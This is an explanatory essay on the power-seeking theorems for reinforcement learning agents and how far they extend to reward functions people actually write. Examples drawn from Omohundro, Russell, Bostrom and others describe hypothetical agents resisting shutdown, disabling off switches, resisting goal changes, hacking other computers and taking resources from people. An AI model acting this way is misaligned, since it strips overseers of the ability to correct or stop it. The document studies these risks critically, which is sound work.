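# Do power-seeking results for random reward functions hold for the reward functions people write?

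## What the power-seeking theorems prove

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each situation an artificial agent can be in, and a training procedure pushes the agent towards behaviour that collects a high total. The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about the behaviour that collects the highest possible total. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proved that in many environments most reward functions make it optimal to stay switched on and keep options open. The paper gave a formal version of instrumental convergence, Stephen Omohundro and Nick Bostrom's earlier, informal thesis that some means, such as survival or resources, serve a wide range of final goals.

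In these theorems, "most" refers to a count over every way of shuffling rewards among the states of an environment. In all but very small environments, nearly all of those shuffles look like nothing a person would write down. In the arcade game Pac-Man, for example, the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. For any rule that assigns rewards to the game's screens, at least half of the ways to shuffle those rewards among the screens make it best in the long run, ties aside, for Pac-Man to dodge the ghost in front of him. Whether the same holds for the one rule a programmer chooses to write is a separate question.

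### States, policies and the long run

Turner and colleagues work with Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. Such a process has a finite list of states and a finite list of actions. In Pac-Man a state is one complete screen, with the maze, the remaining pellets and the position of every ghost. A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, and it depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so the route by which the player got there makes no difference. A policy is a rule for acting: it names an action for every state. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to every state, and a discount rate $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, shrinks the rewards that lie further ahead, so that a reward $t$ steps away counts for $\gamma^t$ of its face value. Starting from state $s$, a policy $\pi$ earns a total of

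$$V_R^{\pi}(s,\gamma)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbb{E}\left[R(s_t)\right].$$

An optimal policy earns the largest total that any policy can. The usual symbol for that largest total is $V_R^*(s,\gamma)$.

The theorems depend on a second way of reading the sum. Each policy produces a list of how often, after discounting, the agent visits each state. The policy's value is the sum of these entries, each multiplied by the reward of its state. The environment alone determines which lists are possible, and the reward function only selects among them. It is therefore possible to hold the environment fixed and study which lists have the highest value as the reward function varies.

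A terminal state is one where every action leads back to the same state. Pac-Man's "game over" screen is an example, and models of a robot's task often represent shutdown in the same way. An agent in a terminal state collects that state's reward forever. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, policies are compared only by their average reward per time step, so rewards collected before the final state or loop, even over a hundred screens, stop affecting the comparison. The main theorem of the 2021 paper is about policies that are optimal in this sense, called average-optimal policies.

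### Three endings for Pac-Man

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), which extends the results beyond optimal agents, gives a small example with three endings. Pac-Man stands next to a ghost. He dies immediately if he goes left, but if he goes right he survives and can end at either a cherry or an apple. Suppose a reward function gives 10 to the ghost ending, 5 to the cherry and 0 to the apple, so that dying earns the most reward. These three rewards can be assigned to the three endings in six ways.

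| Ghost | Cherry | Apple | Best ending | Best first move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Cherry | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Cherry | Right |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Apple | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Apple | Right |

Two of the six arrangements make death best and four make survival best. This is true for any three different rewards, because the ghost gets the largest in two of the six arrangements. In any arrangement where death is best, swapping the ghost's reward with either the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best. Each arrangement that favours death therefore yields two that favour survival, and no arrangement is produced twice. The ratio grows with the number of endings. If death is one of a thousand endings, all with different rewards, it is best in one arrangement in a thousand.

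The two-to-one ratio is a ratio of rows in the table. It would give the odds that a programmer's reward favours survival only if programmers were equally likely to pick each row, and the example includes no information about how they pick. A programmer who wants Pac-Man to walk into the ghost, perhaps to test the game-over screen, can write the first row, and one who wants him to get fruit will write one of the lower four.

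### Power as average success

Up to this point "keeping options open" has only meant having more endings within reach. Turner and colleagues also define a quantity, POWER in capitals, for how much a given state lets an agent achieve. They start from a view in philosophy on which power is the ability to achieve a range of goals. The optimal value $V_R^*$ measures how well an agent can do by one reward function, so its average over many reward functions measures how well the agent can do across many goals. With two corrections, that average becomes their definition:

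$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal D}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal D}\left[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The definition subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent is already in $s$ and has no control over that reward. The factor in front turns a discounted sum into a per-step figure; without it, the total would generally grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

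In a simple example, each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. At a terminal state the agent receives the same reward forever, so $V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)$ equals $\gamma R(s)/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying by the factor $(1-\gamma)/\gamma$ leaves $R(s)$, which averages 1/2, so the POWER of being shut down is 1/2. If the agent can instead either stay where it is forever or move to a neighbouring state and stay there forever, an optimal agent settles in the state with the higher reward. The larger of two uniform random numbers averages 2/3, so POWER is 2/3. With three states to settle in it would be 3/4, and with $n$ it would be $n/(n+1)$, so each further option adds less than the one before.

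POWER also depends on how often the agent can visit a state. In one example, the agent can stay in its current state or alternate between that state and a neighbour, but it cannot stay at the neighbour. The current state's POWER is $\frac{1}{1+\gamma}\left(\frac{2}{3}+\frac{\gamma}{2}\right)$. This is close to 2/3 for an agent that weighs only the next step (γ near 0) and falls to 7/12 for a perfectly patient one (γ near 1), because the agent can collect the neighbour's reward only every second step.

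The definition of power-seeking compares actions. One action seeks more POWER than another if the states it leads to have, on average, at least as much POWER. The definition sets no threshold above which an action counts as power-seeking on its own.

One difficulty, which the paper acknowledges, is that POWER depends on $\mathcal D$. If $\mathcal D$ consists of the single reward function that gives 1 in the terminal state and 0 everywhere else, then the terminal state has as much POWER as any state can. Whether a switched-off agent has little power therefore depends on the collection of reward functions, and a theorem has to specify that collection.

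### What "most" counts

The theorems specify the collection using orbits. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all variants produced by shuffling its rewards among the states. The six rows of the table form one orbit. If a reward function gives a reward of 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, its orbit has as many members as there are states. Orbits are usually far larger. With twenty states and twenty different rewards, an orbit has about 2.4 quintillion members.

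Take any two quantities $f_1$ and $f_2$ that depend on the reward function. For instance, $f_1$ might be 1 when going right is optimal and 0 otherwise, with $f_2$ doing the same for going left. Then $f_1$ is at least $f_2$ "for most reward functions" when, for every reward function $R$,

$$\left|\{R'\in \mathrm{orbit}(R): f_1(R')>f_2(R')\}\right|\;\ge\;\left|\{R'\in\mathrm{orbit}(R): f_1(R')<f_2(R')\}\right|.$$

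The paper states this for probability distributions over reward functions. A single reward function is the special case of a distribution with all its weight on one point. Neither side counts ties, so at least half of every orbit agrees with the inequality or ties. Turner and Tadepalli later put a factor $n$ on the right-hand side, so that $f_1$ must be larger at least $n$ times as often as it is smaller. The 2021 definition is the case $n=1$.

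This notion is demanding because every orbit has to pass, so a designer cannot find a family of reward functions whose shuffled versions mostly favour shutdown. But it is undemanding about what happens within an orbit, where each member counts equally, however likely people are to write it. Turner and colleagues note in a footnote that they use the counting measure on each orbit, although some members may in practice be likelier choices than others. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates the model for a philosophical discussion and calls it "orbital" for this reason. It also uses an agent's credences over reward functions to derive a credence that a given act is optimal. An orbit count gives such a credence directly only for someone who thinks all the members are equally likely.

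The count becomes a probability in one case, when each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution. Shuffling the states then leaves the distribution over reward functions unchanged, so its orbit has one member and "for most" reduces to an ordinary inequality between probabilities. The theorems give direct forecasts for rewards that are random in this way.

Two comparisons of this kind also don't establish an ordering of three states. For most distributions, the terminal state has no more POWER than the hopping state described above, and for most distributions, the hopping state has no more POWER than the state with two places to settle. But these need not be the same distributions, so the full ordering may not hold for most of them.

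The power-seeking results apply to individual reward functions and do not depend on any uncertainty about which one the agent will optimise. For a known reward function, though, the theorem describes the function's orbit and doesn't determine whether the function itself belongs to the half that favours keeping options open. To learn that, someone who knows the function and the environment would have to work out the optimal policy.

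### Larger sets of lasting outcomes

Under average reward, a policy's value depends only on the share of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. These shares form a recurrent state distribution, called a "lasting outcome" here. Staying on one screen forever is a lasting outcome, and so is cycling endlessly through five screens.

The main theorem compares two sets of lasting outcomes that the agent can reach from the same state. Suppose that some swapping of states turns every outcome in the smaller set into an outcome in the larger one, so that the larger set contains a copy of the smaller, and that the other outcomes worth considering share no states with these two sets. Then, for most reward functions, the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller to contain an average-optimal outcome. If the larger set also contains an outcome outside the copy that is strictly best under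 some reward function, the same claim with the two sets exchanged is false.

One corollary applies to shutdown. If there are at least two states in which the agent could stay for ever, then for any one of them, most reward functions favour a lasting outcome other than staying there. This implies little about an ordinary state, such as the middle of a room, because a robot may cross it or pause there on the way to something better. But a terminal state has no exit, so an agent that means to end up elsewhere must avoid it entirely. In the paper's Pac-Man example, going left leads to immediate death, while the other directions lead to thousands of lasting outcomes. The paper concludes that average-optimal policies tend not to go left, and notes that this holds even though most of the reward functions counted look nothing like the game's real score.

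The proof uses the same kind of swap as the table. Let $\phi$ be the swap, which exchanges states in pairs, so applying it twice changes nothing. Suppose that under some reward function $R$ the best outcome in the smaller set, $d'$, earns strictly more than anything in the larger set. After $\phi$ permutes the rewards, the copy of $d'$ in the larger set earns what $d'$ earned before. Each outcome in the smaller set earns what its copy in the larger set earned before, which was less than $d'$ earned, so the larger set now has the best outcome of the two. The condition about shared states lets the swap leave every other outcome unchanged, so no third option can affect the comparison. Because a permutation never maps two different reward functions to the same one, each reward function that favours the smaller set has its own partner in the same orbit that favours the larger set. Within each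 orbit, at least as many reward functions therefore favour the larger set as favour the smaller one.

Turner explained this less formally in an interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP. If a reward function favours death by this ghost, swapping the rewards for that game-over screen and the one for dying on level 53 gives a reward function that favours surviving for another fifty levels.

The argument doesn't depend on what a reward function is for. The partner exists because of combinatorics, whether or not anyone would want an agent that values a game-over screen on level 53 above everything else. The stronger version doesn't depend on purpose either. The 2021 paper left open whether many swaps imply a stronger tendency than one, and Turner and Tadepalli showed that they do. If $n$ suitable swaps never produce the same variant twice, at least $n$ members of the orbit favour the larger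 set for each one that favours the smaller. In the three-ending example, $n$ is 2. It could be enormous in a rich environment, but it would still describe only a ratio of variants.

A companion result holds at every discount rate, so it does not assume extreme patience. Roughly, if the futures open after one action contain a copy of the futures open after another, then for most reward functions the first action both seeks more POWER and is more likely to be optimal. On the podcast, Turner gave the example of a shopping trip on which you can call a friend to ask for a lift or to say that you never want to see them again. Either way, you can still do everything you could have done alone, but if you ask for a lift, you might also get one. The result requires the copy to be exact at every step, a condition Turner called delicate. The average-reward theorem is easier to apply because it compares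 only where the agent ends up.

### How far the authors take it

Small decisions about how to model an environment can determine whether the result holds. The Pac-Man conclusion relies on a game-over screen that shows the final position of the board, so that deaths in different places count as different states. Filan asked what happens if every death leads to the same screen. Turner answered that average-optimal policies then need not favor staying alive, because dying now and dying later give the same average reward in the long run. Filan suggested that this made perfectly patient agents a bad model of how a smart agent would play, and Turner agreed, saying he would instead look at agents with a discount rate high but below 1. Irregular randomness in an environment is also enough to break an exact symmetry between sets of outcomes. Turner suspected that the theorems weaken gradually when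 a symmetry is only approximate, but he had no proof, and the paper lists "almost similar" sets of outcomes as future work.

Seeking POWER can also fail to be optimal for most reward functions, even in a very small environment. An appendix to the paper gives a case with two first moves and uniform random rewards. One move leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and the other to a state with POWER 2/3, yet the first move is optimal with probability only 1/3. The first state can reach every lasting outcome that the second can, plus one more. For two-thirds of reward functions, the best outcome is one that both states can reach, and going through the more powerful state is a detour. Turner's teleportation example has the same structure. Someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one could first upgrade the device to reach the last place, but for nearly every destination the upgrade would waste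 time. The main theorem is consistent with this, because it compares sets of outcomes and does not guarantee that the route to the best one passes through the state with the most POWER. When the two branches of a fork lead to entirely separate sets of outcomes, and one set contains a copy of the other, the move that seeks POWER is also the one that tends to be optimal. Turner and his coauthors think such forks are reasonably common in environments with irreversible actions, but this is a judgement they do not prove.

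Optimality is also a strong assumption. Some policy has you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to conclude that you have the power to win the lottery. The paper gives the example of an agent with 10^(10^10) actions. In one state, half the actions lead to one ending and half to another. In a second state there are three endings, but two of them can each be reached by only one action. An optimal agent can do more from the second state, but an agent that learns by trial and error will almost never find those two actions, so it is better off in the first. The paper defines a variant of POWER relative to the policy the agent can actually find, but its main theorems are still about optimal policies.

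The theorems in "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" apply to optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. The paper notes that most real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal. Turner and his co-authors expect the main conclusions to generalise, and they conjecture that very patient optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. However, they have no formal account of when seeking POWER takes power away from anyone else, and they say that their results do not mathematically prove that a superintelligent system would seek power. Turner went further on the podcast, saying that the paper by itself should not significantly change anyone's estimate of the risk from real AI systems.

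Turner draws bolder conclusions in his doctoral dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He starts from the theorem that most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation and suggests that an intelligent agent would "very probably" resist correction, reasoning that most agent goals conflict with ours. He also considers the objection that no designer would be foolish enough to give a powerful system an objective as narrow as proving one mathematical conjecture. He replies that the example is not special, because under instrumental convergence the outcome is the same for the vast majority of possible formal objectives. But the objection was about the objectives designers would pick, and the theorems give no reason to think that these resemble the rest of their orbits in this respect.

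Turner and colleagues are more cautious on this point in their 2021 paper. They write that without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power-seeking wherever their conditions hold. But they note that we do have prior information, because AI designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Even so, they add, it may be hard to specify reward functions in the orbit that do not reward bad power-seeking. The paper contains no theorem about how hard that is.

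## Why the result may extend to any training procedure that can be aimed

Training rarely finds an optimal policy, so a theorem about optimal policies may have little bearing on the agents people train. Turner and Tadepalli dropped the assumption of optimality. They noticed that the swapping argument only requires the agent's choice to move when someone moves the rewards. They call a decision procedure with this property retargetable, and they prove that such procedures choose from the larger set of outcomes under most of their inputs, whether or not they maximise anything.

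### Three conditions and a count

Let $A$ be the smaller set of outcomes and $B$ the larger, such as the ghost ending and the two fruit endings in the Pac-Man example. A procedure takes an input $\theta$ from some allowed set $\Theta$. The input is usually a reward function, but it can be any setting whose entries one can permute. Write $f(B\mid\theta)$ for the probability that the procedure ends up in $B$. The procedure is $n$-fold retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if each orbit has $n$ permutations $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ that meet three conditions for every input $\theta$ in the orbit that makes $A$ likelier than $B$:

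1. Each permutation moves the choice, so that $f(B\mid\phi_i\theta)>f(A\mid\phi_i\theta)$.
2. Each permuted input $\phi_i\theta$ still belongs to $\Theta$.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same input, even from different starting points: $\phi_i\theta\neq\phi_j\theta'$ whenever $i\neq j$.

The proof repeats the earlier swap $n$ times and counts. Suppose $k$ members of an orbit favour $A$. The permutation $\phi_1$ turns them into $k$ members that favour $B$, $\phi_2$ yields another $k$, and so on up to $\phi_n$. By the third condition none of these appears twice, and by the second they all count as allowed inputs. Hence

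$$\left|\{\theta'\in\mathrm{orbit}(\theta): B\text{ likelier}\}\right|\;\ge\; n\left|\{\theta'\in\mathrm{orbit}(\theta): A\text{ likelier}\}\right|.$$

Ties aside, at least $n/(n+1)$ of every orbit favours the larger set. For $n=1$ that is the "at least half" of the 2021 paper.

Turner and Tadepalli apply the stronger bound to a toy environment from the earlier paper, in which an agent can stay forever in a terminal state or in any of three other states. The terminal state's reward can be swapped with that of any of the other three, so $n$ is 3, and at least three-quarters of each orbit must favour avoiding the terminal state, up from half under the earlier bound. They also suggest, without calculating it, that perhaps only one reward function in a million makes it average-optimal for Pac-Man to die immediately.

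### Which procedures qualify

The three-ending Pac-Man example is small enough to check several procedures by hand. The rewards are again 10, 5 and 0, which can be arranged in six ways. For each procedure, the table counts the arrangements in which Pac-Man is more likely to survive, more likely to die, or equally likely to do either.

| Procedure | Survival likelier | Death likelier | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
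| Picks the highest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Picks the lowest reward | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice, temperature 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Satisficer, threshold 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Picks an ending at random | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always picks the ghost | 0 | 6 | 0 |

A Boltzmann chooser picks each ending with probability proportional to $e^{u/T}$, where $u$ is the ending's reward and the temperature $T$ sets how random the choice is. At temperature 1, it survives about 0.7% of the time when the ghost is worth 10 and 99.3% of the time when the ghost is worth 5. At temperature 20, the choice is so random that survival is more likely than death in all six arrangements, because two of the three endings are survival.

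The satisficer picks at random among the endings that meet its threshold. With a threshold of 3, the endings worth 10 and 5 are acceptable. If the ghost is worth 0, Pac-Man always survives. Otherwise, the ghost is one of the two acceptable endings, and he survives half the time. With a threshold of 0, every ending is acceptable, and he survives two times in three, whatever the arrangement. Averaged over the arrangements, settling for less than the best ending does not make death more common here.

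A Pac-Man who presses random buttons soon runs into a ghost, but one who picks a random ending from the whole game and then steers towards it usually has to stay alive for a long time. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel at random and driving to a random destination. Picking an ending at random counts as retargetable only trivially, because no input makes death more likely than survival, so there is nothing to redirect. The formal term therefore covers some procedures that nobody can aim. The procedure that always picks the ghost doesn't qualify, because no permutation of its input changes what it does.

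Most of these cases follow from a general theorem. It covers every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that $B$ contains $n$ copies of $A$ and the swaps leave the full set of options unchanged. If two outcomes are swapped along with their utilities, such a procedure swaps its probabilities to match. The bound also holds for quantilisers, which choose at random from the top fraction of a list of options and which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016 as a safer alternative to maximisers. The result gives reason to doubt that weaker optimisation will by itself make most objectives harmless.

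But requiring copies is stricter than requiring more options. Suppose going right offers Pac-Man only two gambles: a 70% chance of the cherry and 30% of the apple, or the reverse. He still has two options on the right and one on the left, but if the three rewards are 10, 9 and 0, a maximiser goes left in four of the six arrangements. When the ghost on the left is worth 9, the better gamble has an expected reward of only 7. No relabelling turns a certain outcome into a gamble, so the larger set contains no copy of the smaller one, and the theorem doesn't apply.

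The procedure must also have no built-in preference for the smaller set. If the satisficer with threshold 3 instead accepts the ghost ending whenever that ending is good enough, and looks further only when it isn't, it dies in four arrangements out of six. Treating one outcome as the default has reversed the count. The result on quantilisers has a similar limit, because the proof assumes that every option starts out equally likely. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that it extends to starting distributions in which each option in the larger set is at least as likely as any in the smaller. Even the conjecture would not cover a starting distribution concentrated on harmless options.

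### What the Montezuma's Revenge analysis proves

Turner and Tadepalli's richer example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player moves through rooms full of traps and collects keys, swords, torches and amulets. The game was long notorious among researchers because its rewards are so rare. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether an agent tends to leave the first room, which contains one key and a locked way out.

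Turner and Tadepalli begin with the agent's first action. It has five options, one of which is climbing down the ladder. If the input assigns a reward to each action, a reward-maximising agent chooses something other than "down" under at least four times as many arrangements of those rewards as it chooses "down". If the agent dies unless it climbs down, most rewards over actions therefore lead to death, while most rewards over final outcomes favour staying alive. The game and the theorem are the same in both cases, but the rewards are shuffled among actions in the first and among final outcomes in the second. Turner and Tadepalli regard retargetability over actions as less worrying and less useful than retargetability over final outcomes.

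Next, the paper lets the input assign any reward to any screen, and considers the screen the agent sees after 1,000 steps. The possible screens that can be reached only by leaving the first room greatly outnumber the rest, because they include other rooms and many more combinations of score and inventory. For an agent that maximises the reward of the final screen, the theorem therefore gives a tendency to leave the first room. The strength of this tendency, $n$, is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. The paper gives no figure for $n$.

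Few people would write a separate number for every screen, so the paper also covers a reward with only four weights, which adds a fixed amount for each key, sword, torch and amulet shown at the end. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. One that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet, so the key's weight can be swapped with any of the other three. If the weights are positive, the proof shows that at least three times as many ways of assigning them to the items favor leaving as favor staying.

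That bound is weaker than it could be. The list of attainable inventories includes a sword and a key together, and if both have positive weights, the pair is worth more than the key alone. A maximiser therefore leaves the room under *every* choice of positive weights, including whichever one a programmer has in mind. This follows without counting over shuffled rewards, because there is more to collect outside the room and the reward rises with each item collected.

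The step from maximisers to trained agents is less secure. Retargetability has been proved for a simple learner that chooses among five opening actions over 100 trials. On each trial, it explores with probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise repeats the best action it has found so far. The chance that it never tries the best of the five is at most $(1-\epsilon/4)^{100}$, which is below 0.6% if it explores a fifth of the time. It therefore nearly always learns what a maximiser would choose.

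For learning to play the game itself, they give an argument but report no training runs. A deep Q-network, an influential algorithm from 2015, had a published score of zero in this game, from which they infer that it never picked up the first key. If so, it would get the same reward however the items were weighted, and no choice of weights could get it out of the room. They next imagine an algorithm that explores three more rooms, and assume that it goes for the highest-reward inventory it has found. If some weights kept that agent in the first room, the key must have a higher weight than the sword, and swapping the two weights would send the agent out for the sword. They judge that Go-Explore, a 2021 method that explores the game well, is probably even more retargetable. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that the trained agent pursues whatever earns the most reward among the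 things it knows how to get.

### Why useful training should be retargetable

Turner and Tadepalli generalize from this comparison. A good training method works for many tasks. A method that can train an agent to do whatever the reward specifies is more useful than one that can only train it to clean rooms, and with the more useful method, changing the reward changes the outcome. If an agent can reach most outcomes only by first staying switched on or gaining resources, then a method that can be aimed at most outcomes will produce power-seeking agents for most settings of the reward.

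"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" (2022) gives the example of a reward of 1 for the starting state of Montezuma's Revenge and 0 for everything else. Almost any algorithm will learn to stand still. If the 1 moves to the end of the game, a weak algorithm learns nothing, because it never finds the reward, while a strong one learns to beat the game. The strong algorithm's ability to learn what is rewarded makes it both more useful and more retargetable. The paper explains that agents at the time were harmless because they could not learn action sequences long enough to keep themselves running against their designers' wishes, and that more capable training would remove this protection. It also suggests that advanced training gives agents internal goals that vary with the reward, but labels this as speculation. A footnote cites Turner's own argument that a trained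 agent need not pursue reward.

A training method can be useful without being retargetable in the sense the theorem needs. It is useful if people can aim it at the tasks they care about. For the theorem to apply to rewards over screens, the method must also respond to shuffled versions of those rewards, most of which would look like random noise to a human. Turner and Tadepalli remark that rewards based on a few features train competent agents more easily, because reward and features vary together in a regular way. A method could therefore work well for every reward a person would write but fail on nearly all the shuffled versions. Its usefulness would then be evidence of retargetability only within a much smaller family of rewards. Four different item weights, for example, have only 24 arrangements, and the count must be redone for such a family.

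### From most settings to the settings people use

A capable training procedure will also faithfully follow a harmless objective, such as a reward for standing still. Retargetability from $A$ to $B$ does not stop a designer from aiming at $A$, because the designer has to find only one arrangement of rewards that favours it. A programmer can still send Pac-Man into the ghost, for example, even though more arrangements favour survival. There are more because one swap can turn every arrangement that favours death into one that favours survival, while no single permutation does the reverse for every arrangement that favours survival.

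People's preferences among rewards could cancel the tendency if they were strong enough. Suppose people are at most $k$ times as likely to write a given reward that favours $A$ as to write any one of its $n$ permuted partners. The odds that the chosen reward favours $B$ are then at least $n/k$ to one. If $n$ is 1,000 and people are ten times as likely to write the harmless reward as any one partner, the odds are still a hundred to one. The argument requires people to spread their choices fairly widely over an orbit, and they don't do this for rewards over whole screens. Nobody would write most of the partners, so $k$ has no useful upper limit, and even a huge $n$ doesn't show that the chosen reward is likely to favour $B$.

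Turner and Tadepalli say that their results do not prove that people will build unaligned, power-seeking agents. They list cases where the results don't apply or are no cause for concern, such as a training procedure that isn't retargetable over final outcomes, or an agent aligned with human interests, like a robotic cartographer that we would want to keep itself from being deactivated. They also say that nobody yet understands how to align highly intelligent agents, so harmless aims exist but we may not know how to hit them. This worry is reasonable, but the theorem doesn't establish it. The theorem's count would support it if designers' mistakes were scattered evenly over an orbit, but leaving an important feature out of a reward function is very different from shuffling the rewards of all its states.

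Later writers have also read the result narrowly. Elstner, who wrote an explainer of the theorems, agreed in an online discussion that Turner's work alone concerns an ensemble of possible agents and does not show that any particular one will probably seek power. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the proven case as "optimal policies under symmetric reward distributions". Shuffling leaves a symmetric distribution unchanged, and the rewards people write don't form such a distribution. David Thorstad, in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, treats the 2022 paper as a follow-up to the 2021 model and expects many of his objections to carry over.

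Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to narrow the gap in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They point out that training shapes an agent's goals, so these are not a random draw from all possible rewards, and they apply the theorem only to reward functions under which the agent's behaviour in training was optimal. Shuffling the rewards of states that the agent never visited keeps a reward function within this set, which satisfies the second condition. They prove that in a new situation cut off from every state seen in training, at least $n/(n+1)$ of these goals favour avoiding shutdown, where $n$ is a number of states to which a sufficiently patient agent can keep returning. To turn this fraction into a probability, they assume that training picks one of the compatible goals uniformly at random. The set of compatible goals is smaller and more relevant than a full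 orbit, but its members still count equally, and real training may favour some of them heavily.

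## Why power may serve a chosen goal as well as a random one

Omohundro and Bostrom originally argued for instrumental convergence by considering whether survival, resources and freedom of action would help an agent achieve a given goal. Their argument doesn't depend on counting reward functions. If these things help with the goals people actually write, the argument applies to those goals even though they are a small and unusual part of their orbits.

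### Robots that fetch coffee and play chess

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, imagined a robot whose only goal is to play good chess. The robot can't play chess while it is off, so it has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, even though its programmer wrote nothing about self-protection. On his website, Self-Aware Systems, Omohundro extends the example. If someone changed the robot's goal so that it also played checkers, it would play less chess, so it has a reason to resist the change. Other people's computers could run chess programs, so it has a reason to break into them. He calls these "drives", which he defines as "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted".

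Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on artificial intelligence, makes the same argument in Scientific American about a robot whose sole instruction is to fetch coffee. The robot cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its off switch. In both examples, the goal is harmless in itself and a person might choose it.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, extended the argument to a wide range of final goals and situations, and inferred that many intelligent agents will probably pursue some of the same means. One is survival, because an agent whose goal extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it by continuing to exist. Bostrom valued the thesis because it helps predict behaviour when the final goal is unknown. He also noted that if designers succeed in giving an agent the goal they chose, one can predict that it will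 pursue that goal. Both ideas apply to the chess example, because we know the goal and can work out which means serve it.

For a known goal, the argument doesn't require a probability distribution, but it depends on several facts about the case. Shutdown must make the agent less successful at the goal, the agent must be able to prevent it, and preventing it must advance the goal more than it sets the goal back. The agent must also be able to work this out. Any of these conditions can fail. Bostrom points out that software that can copy itself may have little reason to protect any one copy, and that an agent may gain nothing by trying to expand if it has no easy way to acquire resources or if rivals already hold them.

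*The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), a critique on a Utrecht University site, objects that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space its designers defined. This is true of ordinary chess programs, which rank board positions, because no board position represents someone switching the program off. The objection is much weaker for a coffee-fetching robot, which has to plan in the physical world, where its off switch is.

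### Resources in a region the agent does not care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, proved a version of the argument for a single, fixed goal. Their world consists of separate regions, each in one of finitely many states. The agent has a pool of resources, such as energy, matter or technology. At every step it divides resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it sends to a region determine what it can do there, and its actions may use resources up or produce new ones. The agent chooses the plan whose final states $s_i$ have the highest total utility,

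$$U(s)=\sum_i U_i(s_i).$$

Suppose people live in region $h$, and the agent is indifferent to that region, meaning that $U_h$ has the same value whatever happens there. Let $u$ be the most the agent can achieve in the other regions without any resources from $h$. If it can extract resources from $h$ without using up what it puts in, and those resources would let it achieve more than $u$ elsewhere, then every optimal plan extracts resources from $h$. This is because a plan that takes nothing from $h$ achieves at most $u$ plus the constant value of $U_h$, and a plan that extracts those resources can achieve more.

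An agent that cares only a little about the region $h$ may still take resources from it. Let $\Delta$ be the difference in utility between the best and worst states of $h$. Benson-Tilsen and Soares show that the agent takes resources from $h$ whenever the utility gained elsewhere is greater than $\Delta$.

They illustrate this with a toy world of cells that each hold 0, 1 or X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns the cell into X and yields one unit of energy. It can use one unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose there are ten 0s outside the region $h$ and four 1s inside it, and the agent gets one point for each 1 outside. Without touching $h$, it can burn five of the ten cells and flip the other five, for five points. If it burns the four cells in $h$ first, it can flip four 0s, burn three of the remaining six and flip the last three, for seven points. Now suppose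 it also gets $w$ points for each 1 in $h$. Burning the cells in $h$ gains two points outside and loses $4w$ inside, so the agent burns them if $w$ is below one half and leaves them alone if $w$ is above one half.

The people in $h$ are safe in that second case because their cells already hold what the agent wants. If they preferred some of the cells to be 0, an agent that valued 1s would burn or flip nearly all of those cells. For the people to be safe, the agent has to care about the region in roughly the right way as well as strongly enough.

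The theorem assumes that resources only add options and that holding them has no downside. It also assumes that the agent maximises perfectly and is not part of its environment, so the model represents the agent's own survival only crudely. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their results may be of little use for predicting which plans a more limited algorithm would find.

Whether an agent would benefit from taking resources from people is a question of fact, and they argue that a very powerful agent would. They estimate that each square metre of land gets around $10^7$ joules of energy a day from sunlight and holds another $10^8$ joules in plants and other living matter. The greater energy available in space would not protect the Earth, because an agent could use both. They concede that trading with people might be the easiest way for an agent to get resources if it is not much more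 powerful than humanity as a whole.

### Power as a choice among lotteries

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025) drops the assumptions about regions and resources. The paper describes an agent moving through a decision tree, where some branches depend on the agent's choices and others on chance. Each strategy gives a lottery, which is a list of probabilities for the possible final outcomes. The agent's power at a given point is the set of lotteries it can still choose from. The agent maximises expected utility, and its utility function represents its final goals.

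Tarsney uses a random agent to express ignorance about those goals. Its utility function comes from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, as an orbit count does. The distribution also rules out no range of utility functions, and gives probability zero to complete indifference among outcomes. He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for a choice between a more powerful and a less powerful position:

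- Convergence is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position.
- Convergence is strict if the agent is more likely to choose it.
- Convergence is absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1.

Which of these holds depends on what it means for one set of lotteries to be larger than another. Tarsney considers four answers.

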